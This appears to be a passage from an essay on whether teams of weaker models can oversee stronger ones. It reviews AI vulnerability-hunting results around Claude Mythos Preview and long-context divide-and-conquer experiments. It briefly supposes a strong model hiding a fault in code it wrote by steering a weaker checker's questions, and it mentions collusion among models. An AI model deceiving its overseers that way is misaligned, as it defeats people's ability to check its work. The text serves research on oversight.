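Chains of faults matter because modern systems have several layers of defence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single fault in an operating system often gives an attacker just one forbidden ability, such as reading protected memory or writing to it. An attacker who can only read can't change anything, and one who can only write doesn't know where to write, because the system puts things in random places. An attacker with both abilities may be able to take over the machine.

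A reviewer who finds only the reading fault may correctly call it minor on its own. In the pounds and newtons case, both modules looked acceptable. Here both parts have a visible fault, and two separate checkers could report both faults correctly without anyone realising how serious they are together.

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) similarly concludes that nobody can judge a company network's security by counting its vulnerabilities, because attackers combine several to get in. The joining step has to work out what each fault requires and what it makes possible, much as a procedure summary can record what a procedure needs and supplies. Most combinations of minor faults, like most pairs of modules, produce no larger flaw.

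### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, under its Project Glasswing programme, limited access to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

The search was divided into parts. The model first ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then each focused on a different file, starting with the most promising, and a final copy checked their reports. But every copy could read and run the whole project, so it could trace a suspected flaw into other files.

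Mythos Preview also combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working attack on Linux, and Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples of this. They could publish few details because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed. Outsiders therefore argued mostly about a handful that had been fixed, and two of these came up repeatedly.

The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The code copied data from the network into a space that could be too small for it, so a stranger could take complete control of the machine. This kind of mistake is well known, and almost everything needed to spot it is in one function.

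The second flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. The code didn't check one end of a range of numbers, which was normally harmless. A later step could write to an invalid location under a condition that looked impossible but could arise, because a comparison between numbers gave wrong answers outside its normal range. Together, these mistakes let a stranger crash the machine. All of this happened within one function, but a reviewer still had to connect several facts that each looked harmless.

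About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Small models and isolated code

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, he argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. He extracted the functions containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD faults and asked eight small or inexpensive models a single question about each one, without giving them tools.

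All eight models found the FreeBSD fault, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text. On the OpenBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning, though Kimi K2 recovered a good part of it. Qwen3 32B had judged the FreeBSD fault very well but called the OpenBSD code robust.

Besides isolating the FreeBSD function, Fort told the models that it handled data from the network and that an important length came from the incoming message. A model that saw only the function might not have known either fact. Fort had therefore connected some of the pieces himself, and he made clear that the test didn't show small models finding such flaws in a whole system. He argued that a well-designed system would supply the models with the right code and context.

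A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the function after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort ran six of the models three times each on the original and repaired code. They found the fault in all 18 runs on the original, but correctly accepted the repaired code in only six of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired code correctly in all three of its runs, and three models never did.

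This makes the score of eight out of eight much less impressive, since some of the models might have reported a vulnerability in almost any code of that kind. An overseer could not rely on such a checker to approve anything. Fort accepted that these models would overwhelm developers with false positives without a system to filter the reports.

### A very small model reads 35,000 files

A week later, in *System Over Model*, Fort tried to show that such a system could work without anyone choosing which code to check. Fort's simple scanner examines every file in a program separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, covering points such as where outside data enters it, and then uses the briefing to look for faults. In further rounds, the model reviews each finding sceptically and can search the rest of the program for particular text.

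Fort first tested the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file that had contained the known fault. Six models found the fault in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file they did not report it. Only three of these models had been in his earlier test of repaired code, so the two tests are only roughly comparable. But GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function all three times when it worked alone, was right all three times with the scanner's extra rounds, though it missed the fault once in the original code.

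He then ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan covered roughly 35,000 files, or 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD, and all the tests of different models cost under $100 in total for model calls.

Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and many were wrong. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence and used coding assistants to help him examine the top 30 to 40, several of which were real. The post's heading lists two confirmed faults in the subsystem where Mythos Preview had found its flaw, but according to the text, the maintainer had confirmed only the first and was adding a fix. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another finding, a memory fault about 26 years old, and had not determined how serious it was.

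This is good evidence that a very small model can find real faults that earlier reviewers missed. It is weaker evidence that small models can replace a strong one, because people and coding assistants made the final judgements. Fort also doesn't list that review among the things the $100 paid for.

The scanner has no stage that compares findings from different files, so nothing in its design would combine two minor faults from distant files. The model can still find a connection if it happens to search for the right thing. In one case, GPT-5.4 nano found that code four calls deep discarded a safety setting. Fort acknowledged that the approach would probably miss many of the more complex logical faults that AISLE's full system had found.

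### Why Semgrep and Vidoc disagreed

Semgrep, which sells code analysis tools, thought Fort's first test had revealed too much to the models. For *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), Semgrep had five models look for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD faults, eight times each. Three were flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source.

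When given the whole file, no model fully identified either fault in any of the 80 runs. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function all eight times, but only once as its main finding. Claude missed the OpenBSD fault every time, and on FreeBSD it usually reached the right function only after naming something else.

The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the function containing the fault. All three flagship models identified the nature of the FreeBSD fault in every run. On OpenBSD, Claude fully explained the fault in one run and found two of the three necessary facts in the other seven. DeepSeek once listed all three facts but concluded that the code was safe.

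Since the flagship models also failed on whole files, the test is better evidence about the effect of narrowing a model's focus than about the difference between weak and strong models. Semgrep concluded that teams should use ordinary software to find suspicious code before a model examines it, and admitted that this conclusion was "not unwelcome", given what the company sells.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells a system for finding vulnerabilities, reported much better results in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 found both faults in all three of its runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD fault every time but never found the OpenBSD fault. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

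Claude missed the OpenBSD vulnerability in all eight of Semgrep's attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's. The two companies had given it different tasks. Semgrep gave it an entire file and simply asked it to find the vulnerability. Vidoc first had it plan how to split the file into chunks, then started a separate agent for each chunk. In the FreeBSD file, one of the 42 chunks was the faulty function. Nobody had to know where the fault was, because some agent would look closely at each function.

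Vidoc's agents could also open any other file to check a suspicion, so splitting the work narrowed each agent's focus without limiting the information available to it. The scoring may have helped too. Semgrep gave full marks only if the fault was a run's main finding, whereas an agent assigned to one chunk didn't have to rank the fault above every other suspicious thing in the file. Vidoc didn't report how many false positives the agents on the other chunks produced.

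Together, the two tests support splitting the work, at least when each worker can look beyond its own part. They don't show that weak models are enough, because Vidoc used two of the strongest models available to the public.

In one of Vidoc's partial results, the model located a flaw but misidentified it. The flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library, which didn't check whether two chosen methods were compatible and so could accept an unsuitable combination. The model noticed that a check was missing but attributed the problem to the length of some data. A joining step that received this report would have had the correct location but an incorrect description of the danger.

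David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test at University College London. They chose six faults publicly linked to Mythos Preview, gave three models the right file or files, and set the same limits on time, text and tool use for each. Only six of 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of them and a Claude model for one, while Kimi K2 had none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of the much older Opus 4, so its result is hard to interpret.)

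The models usually settled too early on another plausible fault in the same file. All nine attempts to find a Linux fault failed, although its file had only 518 lines. To see why that fault was dangerous, a model had to know how code elsewhere would handle two mismatched settings. Yet GPT-5.5 could connect separate events when they were all in one file. It twice found a fault in FFmpeg, a video library, that involved a transfer of data, an early exit and a later clean-up step.

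David and Gervais concluded that the public evidence didn't separate Mythos Preview's ability from the workflow and amount of searching around it.

### Cloudflare's many narrow tasks

Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and used it on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (18 May 2026), other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" in the same setup but fell short at "stitching the pieces together". These models would find an interesting fault, explain well why it mattered, and stop before working out whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine minor faults, the kind that usually sit unnoticed on a list of things to fix, into a serious one.

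Cloudflare's report is the most direct evidence that connecting the pieces is harder than finding them, but it is fairly weak evidence. Cloudflare gave no counts, and it had used Mythos Preview to adapt the setup to that model's strengths. It also sells protection against the attacks it was warning about. The models that fell short were leading models, so we can't tell from the report how small ones would have done.

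The same engineers found that a single agent searched large programs poorly. They estimated that one session on 100,000 lines of code might usefully cover 0.1% of the places worth examining before the model's context window filled up and it began to lose earlier findings. They got better coverage by running many agents, about fifty at a time, each looking for one kind of fault in one area.

Before the search, an agent reads the repository and writes a description of its structure, including where outside data enters and which parts trust one another. Every later agent gets this description, so even agents with narrow tasks have information about the whole system. After the search, another agent with different instructions tries to disprove each finding, but cannot add findings of its own.

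Cloudflare considered the *Trace* stage the most important. Suppose a library shared by 30 programs mishandles unusually long names. The fault matters only in programs that pass the library names from outsiders, and the library's own code doesn't show which ones do. Cloudflare's system starts one tracing agent for each program. The agent uses an index of where each piece of code appears across repositories to decide whether outside input can reach the fault. If it can, the system creates a new search task in that program.

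Cloudflare has split tracing, which is a joining step, into narrow questions. Each agent connects one known fault with one program, so no agent has to consider all 30 at once. Cloudflare found that models reasoned better when it asked separately whether code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault. That supports Christiano's hope that people can break down the joining as well as the checking.

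But tracing starts from a fault that someone has already confirmed, and each agent answers a fixed question. Finding three minor faults that are serious together is more open-ended, and according to Cloudflare, the ability to do this set Mythos Preview apart.

### Finding a fault and exploiting it

On 22 May, Anthropic published figures that seem to fit Cloudflare's impression. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to build partial attacks and combine them into complete ones.

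The ExploitBench test starts from 41 known and repaired faults in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. All the models could trigger the faults. With the same tools and a limit of 300 turns, Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into complete attacks, and no other model produced any. Another model produced two, but with its own private setup.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results and ran the Claude models itself, though the benchmark's creators checked the records. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more independent and also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

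*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished sharply between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

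The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That could mean Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget.

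However, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl and produced four false positives. Curl is a well-tested, widely used tool for transferring data, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding faults on a fixed budget. Epoch thought the model's advantage there was more in producing fewer false positives and better judging which faults were serious. Both would help whoever combines the findings, by leaving fewer wrong ones to consider and giving a better idea of what each fault can do.

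This split between finding and exploiting is partly encouraging for oversight. If weaker models can find most of the individual faults, people can fix them without knowing how an attacker would have combined them, and an attack that needs several faults fails once any one of them is fixed. But developers can't fix everything at once, and an overseer who must approve or reject a system needs to know which minor faults can wait.

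### Later comparisons

AISLE followed up in July with a larger test. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten small models the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities in eight projects. The best model found 65 with four attempts at each. Four different models with one attempt each found a combined 68 on average, and all ten models with four attempts each found a combined 84. Different small models therefore find some of the vulnerabilities that others miss.

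Small models did well on web applications but much worse on large programs in C, a language common in operating systems and encryption software. Of the 11 vulnerabilities that every model missed, nine were in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that this is because a C program builds up its state over many calls, so the evidence for a fault often lies outside the code the model sees. If they are right, this fits the view that checking a system in parts gets harder as more information has to pass between the parts.

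The test did not include a strong model for comparison. AISLE's own system had found all 95 vulnerabilities, so the sample excluded faults that this kind of system can't find. The score of 65 therefore probably overstates the small models' ability.

In August, Semgrep compared 17 combinations of models and basic setups on a single kind of fault, in which a program lets one user reach another user's records. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found only 20 of 144 real faults, which put it fifteenth. The comparison was uneven, because Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of fault, and Semgrep scored it by a different method. A more useful result concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 6.5 times as many of the faults in the best of three setups as in the worst. (One of the setups in Semgrep's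 comparison is its own product.)

A November study is much less favourable to cheap models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 core components of Windows without source code or hints. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens (short pieces of words) per component. A fault counted only if the model could use it to crash Windows.

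| Model | Distinct faults | Cost of search | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $92 | $23 |

The weaker models often read the right code without finding the fault in it. Together, the seven models located faults in 154 functions. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of these and reported faults in 13. This weakens the argument that many weaker models can make up for their limitations by covering all the code, because GLM had already read most of the functions where faults were found.

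However, DeepSeek's text costs much less, so for the price of GPT-6 Sol's search, someone could have run DeepSeek's about 20 times. Letting DeepSeek run longer doesn't look promising, because its finds dropped from ten in the first third of its budget to two in the last, while Sol found 43 in its last third. Twenty fresh searches might do better, since in HoF-Bench, when a small model found a vulnerability at all, it usually did so in only some of its four attempts. Kim and colleagues did not test repeated searches with DeepSeek, nor did they divide the work among agents.

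### Who has done the joining so far

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) divides the work between a stronger model and a small, weaker one. The stronger model identifies a possible fault, chooses what information to look for and gives the final verdict. The small model searches the program and returns what it finds, usually over about ten rounds.

In one case, a function for publishing drafts looks safe because it checks whether the user may publish, but it never checks permission for the particular draft. The small model found that similar functions do check permission for each draft, and that the general rule lets anyone publish. With these facts, the stronger model could identify the flaw.

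Sun and Meng tested 100 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Each stronger model judged 19–26% of the pairs correctly when given the function alone, and 30–42% with the small model's help. The small model handled over 93% of the text, which cut the estimated cost of model calls by a factor of at least 16. But when the system correctly identified a function as vulnerable, its explanation was wrong 26–55% of the time.

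This seems a sensible way to save money, but it lets the strong model choose the questions, which is the job an overseer would least want to give it. If that model had written the code and were hiding a fault, it could avoid asking about it. Even if the small model answered every question honestly, nobody would learn of the fault.

The other projects also relied on strong models or people to connect the pieces. Mythos Preview built Anthropic's chains, and Cloudflare designed its tracing around the same model. After AISLE's kernel scan, Fort and his coding assistants judged the findings. None of these tests had a team of weak models work out which minor faults in a list were dangerous together, so it is plausible but untested that they would fail.

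None of them compared such a team with a strong model on an equal budget, either. David and Gervais set equal limits, and Kim and colleagues allowed equal amounts of text, but both compared one model with another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a fair comparison uses the total cost of the whole process at a fixed standard of quality, because a cheap model can cost more overall if it produces more false leads. For example, if an expert charges $50 to check each report, checking 300 reports from a $100 scan costs $15,000.

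As far as anyone knows, all of these vulnerabilities were also accidents, so the results are weak evidence about flaws that a hostile author has hidden on purpose.

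## What experiments show when people or models see only part of a problem

Outside security, researchers have come closer to fairly comparing a team of weak models with a strong one. They have mostly used questions about long texts, because they know the right answers and can score every method the same way. The earliest of these experiments used people.

### Ten minutes each

In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran the relay experiment that Wentworth later cited against factored cognition. A programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left the code and some notes for another programmer, who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and each would have taken one programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. In all, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

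The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle. They made a lot of progress but never solved it, probably in part because nobody found an error in one line of the program. Every player could see the whole program but had only ten minutes, which wasn't long enough to understand it. One participant said that finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the code, and that reading the notes sometimes took the entire turn. Players did best when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because they could do that without understanding the rest.

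Ought did not draw a firm conclusion from this. Nobody had rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and most players tried only a few puzzles, so they had little chance to develop a method. In an early count of 281 turns, 15 puzzles got fewer than five, and the average was about seven, or 70 minutes per puzzle. That might have been enough for one person, but each newcomer had to spend some of the time catching up. The choice of puzzles, the teams or the software may also have contributed to the poor results. The relay also differs from the trees of workers Ought had in mind, because the players took turns on one shared document rather than answering separate, self-contained questions.

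Ought also tried trees that year, in seven one-hour sessions. In each, 7 to 10 people split up a task, usually a reading question from an American college entrance exam, and generally had 90 seconds for each piece. The time limit made them frantic, so Ought thought it might be better to limit how much each person could read and write instead, perhaps to 400 characters. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

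### One step of an argument

Ought (2020) then tested something closer to a review. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

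Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if they found all its steps acceptable. In debates, by contrast, judges usually see the whole exchange.

When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. When they judged arguments of about four steps, they rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. In a system review where each false claim was a flaw, that would mean one missed flaw and 14 false positives.

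Those figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the results. The rule in effect accepted a step if its most sceptical judge rated it above 23%. Another rule accepted a step if the judgement a quarter of the way up from the lowest was above 50%. Under that rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

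In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together these seem to support the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The mistake was in how the subclaims combined, much like an interaction flaw, and the judges of that step missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

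Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Lines elsewhere in the review showed that they were older and that one had graduated from college, but a 200-character quotation couldn't convey all of this. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, because a paragraph might leave readers with a good impression of a film even though no single sentence praised it.

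Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tried either change. The judges also had help from two people who had read the whole review and who decided how to split the argument and which objections to raise. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people with only a partial view could make those choices themselves.

### Why a weaker team can come out ahead

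Language models tend to get worse at using a text as it gets longer, even when it fits within their input limit. *Oolong* (2025) measures this with questions that require combining information from across the input. On inputs of 8,000 tokens, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 86 out of 100 and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 85. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 46 and GPT-5-mini 41. So a small model that reads a sixteenth of a long text may well be more accurate about that part than a strong model is about the whole, though someone still has to combine the sixteen results.

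Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the ways in which a divided team can lose accuracy. Let ρ be the share of a perfect score that the team keeps. Then

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

Here ρ_task is the share of a perfect score that an ideal manager could keep if every worker sent perfect notes. It is low when short notes can't hold the information the answer depends on. The factor ρ_agg is the fraction of that share the actual manager keeps, and ρ_model is the fraction that remains after the workers' mistakes. If the three are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the team keeps about 65% of a perfect score. Better workers can't make up for a low ρ_task, which is close to the view that how well splitting works depends on how much information the parts must exchange.

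Xu and colleagues also prove that a weak team outperforms a strong model working alone on long enough texts, if the strong model's loss (−log ρ, where ρ is the score) grows faster than the length of the text and the team's loss grows at most in proportion to it. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result is also limited, because a score shrinks exponentially when the loss grows in proportion to length, so the team could be ahead only at lengths where both do badly.

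In the experiments, a planner (the model Qwen2.5-72B) wrote instructions for the workers and for a manager. Each worker read one piece of the text, and the manager, a copy of the same model, combined the replies. The instructions matter even for simple questions. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 3, 9 and 12 while another has 4, 8 and 10. The answer is 4, but if each worker reports the second-smallest number in its own piece, the manager receives only 9 and 8 and can't work out the answer. The planner instead told each worker to report its two smallest numbers.

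In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the main model decide how to split the text. They store the text in a programming environment and give the main model, GPT-5, little more than the text's length and opening. GPT-5 then writes short programs that search the text, cut it up and send pieces to GPT-5-mini. The programs save the replies, so GPT-5 can combine thousands of them without reading them all.

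The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets. In the middle column, GPT-5 could search the text with programs but had no helpers.

| Task | GPT-5 with the text as ordinary input | GPT-5 with programs only | GPT-5 with programs and GPT-5-mini helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a few facts in 1,000 documents | 0 (text too long) | 88 ($0.44) | 91 ($0.99) |
| Answering questions about a code repository | 24 ($0.13) | 58 ($0.18) | 62 ($0.11) |
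| Adding up over nearly every item | 44 ($0.14) | 36 ($0.37) | 56 ($0.43) |
| Comparing pairs of items | 0.1 ($0.16) | 44 ($0.69) | 58 ($0.33) |

### Finding one item, or a few

Dividing a text works very well when the answer is in one place. Xu and colleagues asked models to look up the value for a given key in a long list, a task easy enough for ordinary search software. With a list of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o, a strong model from 2024, was right every time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was right 60% of the time when it read the whole list. When copies of it read separate pieces, they were right 98–100% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

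When the answer requires a few facts from different places, being able to search seems to matter more than having helpers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of GPT-5's improvement came from programs alone. Helpers added only three or four points, which could easily be chance, especially as there were only 150 questions about the 1,000 documents. OpenCode, an existing coding agent running GPT-5 with the text saved in a file, scored slightly higher still, with 94 on the documents and 64 on the code.

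When the open model Qwen3-Coder was both the main model and the helper, adding helpers lowered the score on code questions from 66 to 56. These questions are the closest in the study to a software review, but they are multiple-choice, each depends on a fixed number of files, and none requires finding an unknown fault.

### Adding up over every item

Splitting the input helps more when the answer depends on every item. Xu and colleagues also gave models a long list of numbers and asked for one by rank, such as the fifth largest. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o was right 33% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 11%. Copies of GPT-4o-mini that split the list between them beat GPT-4o at every piece size tested, and were right 45–55% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, went from 9% alone to 57% with the best piece size.

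This is the clearest case here of weaker models beating a stronger one, and the weaker models also combined the partial answers. They probably cost less, too. Xu and colleagues give formulas rather than dollar figures, but both methods process the list about once, and the small model costs much less per token. But they did not report results for a team of GPT-4o copies, which might have done even better. The planner could also revise its instructions after seeing mistakes on examples with known answers, and people checking a new system may have no such examples.

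Zhang and colleagues used a version of the Oolong test in which the model must classify each question in a long list, then combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the list directly and 56 with helpers, at about three times the cost. It scored 36 with programs alone. In similar runs with Qwen3-Coder, a program without helpers could only sort questions by keyword, whereas helpers could read and judge each one.

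The gain from this method depends on the setup. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares results on 199 questions from the same benchmark, with inputs averaging 629,000 tokens. A model given the whole text scored 59%, Zhang and colleagues' method 64%, and a coding agent 72%. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated Zhang and colleagues' main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers, long delays and sharply higher token use.

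Newer strong models may also lose less performance on long inputs. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 62 on *Oolong* at 128,000 tokens, while GPT-5 scored 46. As this loss shrinks, the main advantage of using a team of weaker models shrinks too.

### Comparing pairs

The pairs test looks most like a search for interaction flaws. Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 questions that each require listing every pair of items that meets some condition. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the text directly, although the 32,000-token text fitted easily within its limit. With GPT-5-mini helpers, GPT-5 scored 58. When the helpers could split their own pieces and call further helpers, it scored 76, at about $0.39 a question.

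This is a large improvement on a task where the work seems to grow with the square of the input's length. The models don't have to examine every pair because the question states which property makes a pair count. Helpers can therefore label each item separately, and a short program can compare the labels. Helpers could find mismatched units in the same way, but only if someone asked about units, so Byrnes's objection still applies when the flaw is unknown.

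In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the workers, copies of a model that each read one piece of a text, couldn't know what to report. The researchers hid a character's name in a long film or play script and asked who was speaking. The clues were in how the characters dealt with one another across the script. GPT-4o-mini was right 19% of the time with the whole script and 12–18% of the time when the script was split among copies. Llama 3.1 70B was right 18% of the time with the whole script, 17% with the largest pieces, and 4% with the smallest. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap slightly didn't help.

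All these scores are low, even for models that had the whole script. Still, these results fit the sceptics' view better than the others do. Llama's losses grew as its workers received less of the script, and Xu and colleagues suggest that only a manager that received nearly the whole script again could have recovered the missing connections.

### Long chains of steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which one mistake ruins the whole solution. A player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

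Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini. Every call received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls attempted the same move until one answer led every other by three votes. If a call is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

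1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each call is wrong one time in a thousand. Without voting, a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. If each move is chosen only once it leads by three votes, the chance of even one error in the whole task is about 0.1%, provided the errors are independent.

The errors were independent enough for the method to work. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both. But a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted, because such answers were much more likely to be wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which two calls both failed.

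The method completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more for this task, even if it made no errors. By contrast, the 41 programmers in Ought's relay never found one wrong line. They had to work out what to do next, and nobody repeated their turns independently. GPT-4.1-mini had the strategy in every prompt, and each position contained everything the model needed to choose the next move.

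Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested the execution of a plan, not the insight needed to find one. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way. They also see a safety benefit, since a model with such a narrow task has little opportunity to cause harm or collude with others. Christiano had a similar hope for small, simple questions.

Splitting a sequence of steps among agents can greatly lower their success rate when they have to plan for themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, using matched computing budgets. Every kind of team did worse than single agents on PlanCraft, a planning task based on Minecraft. Single agents succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 28% for teams with a coordinating agent and 17%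 for teams whose members never communicated.

In one PlanCraft example, a single agent made a stone wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up effort that could have gone into planning.

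Financial analysis had the opposite result. Separate agents could study news, company filings and the effect on operations before a coordinator combined their findings, and success rose from 35% to 63%. But across all six kinds of task, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, teams did 2–15% worse than single agents, though this is weak evidence because there were only 20 problems per combination. Teams with a coordinator also had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents.

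Zhang and colleagues found that how a problem is split can matter as much as whether it is split. They gave GPT-5.2 hard problems made of connected subproblems. With programs and helpers, its overall score rose from 39% to 51%, and to 66% with added hints about how to break the problems down. The effect varied widely by subject. Without hints, the score rose from 37% to 93% in chess but fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. With hints, the mathematics and computer science scores both ended slightly above where they had started.

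### Who did the splitting and joining

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-5 split the work and combined the results, while GPT-5-mini only answered questions about the pieces. Both this setup and Sun and Meng's system leave the strong model in charge, which wouldn't suit an overseer who suspects that model.

Weaker models do worse in the main role. When helpers could call further helpers, GPT-5 did better on the pairs test but Qwen3-Coder did not, and its score for adding up fell from 48 to between 26 and 32. Zhang and colleagues traced this to mistakes in the programs Qwen3-Coder wrote, which each extra layer repeated. The first attempt at a split had a large effect on the final score, and worked examples in the instructions improved it, even when they came from unrelated tasks.

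Training can help too. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a very small model, on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder splitting up texts. Qwen3-8B then did the splitting, answering and joining itself. Its scores rose by a median of 28% across the four tasks, and on three of them it came close to GPT-5 given the undivided texts. This is probably the nearest any of these experiments came to a team of only weak models matching a strong model on varied questions. GPT-5 was easier to match, though, because some of the texts were too long for it to read. Qwen3-8B had also learned from a stronger model, so people who want a trusted checker would need some reason to trust that model.

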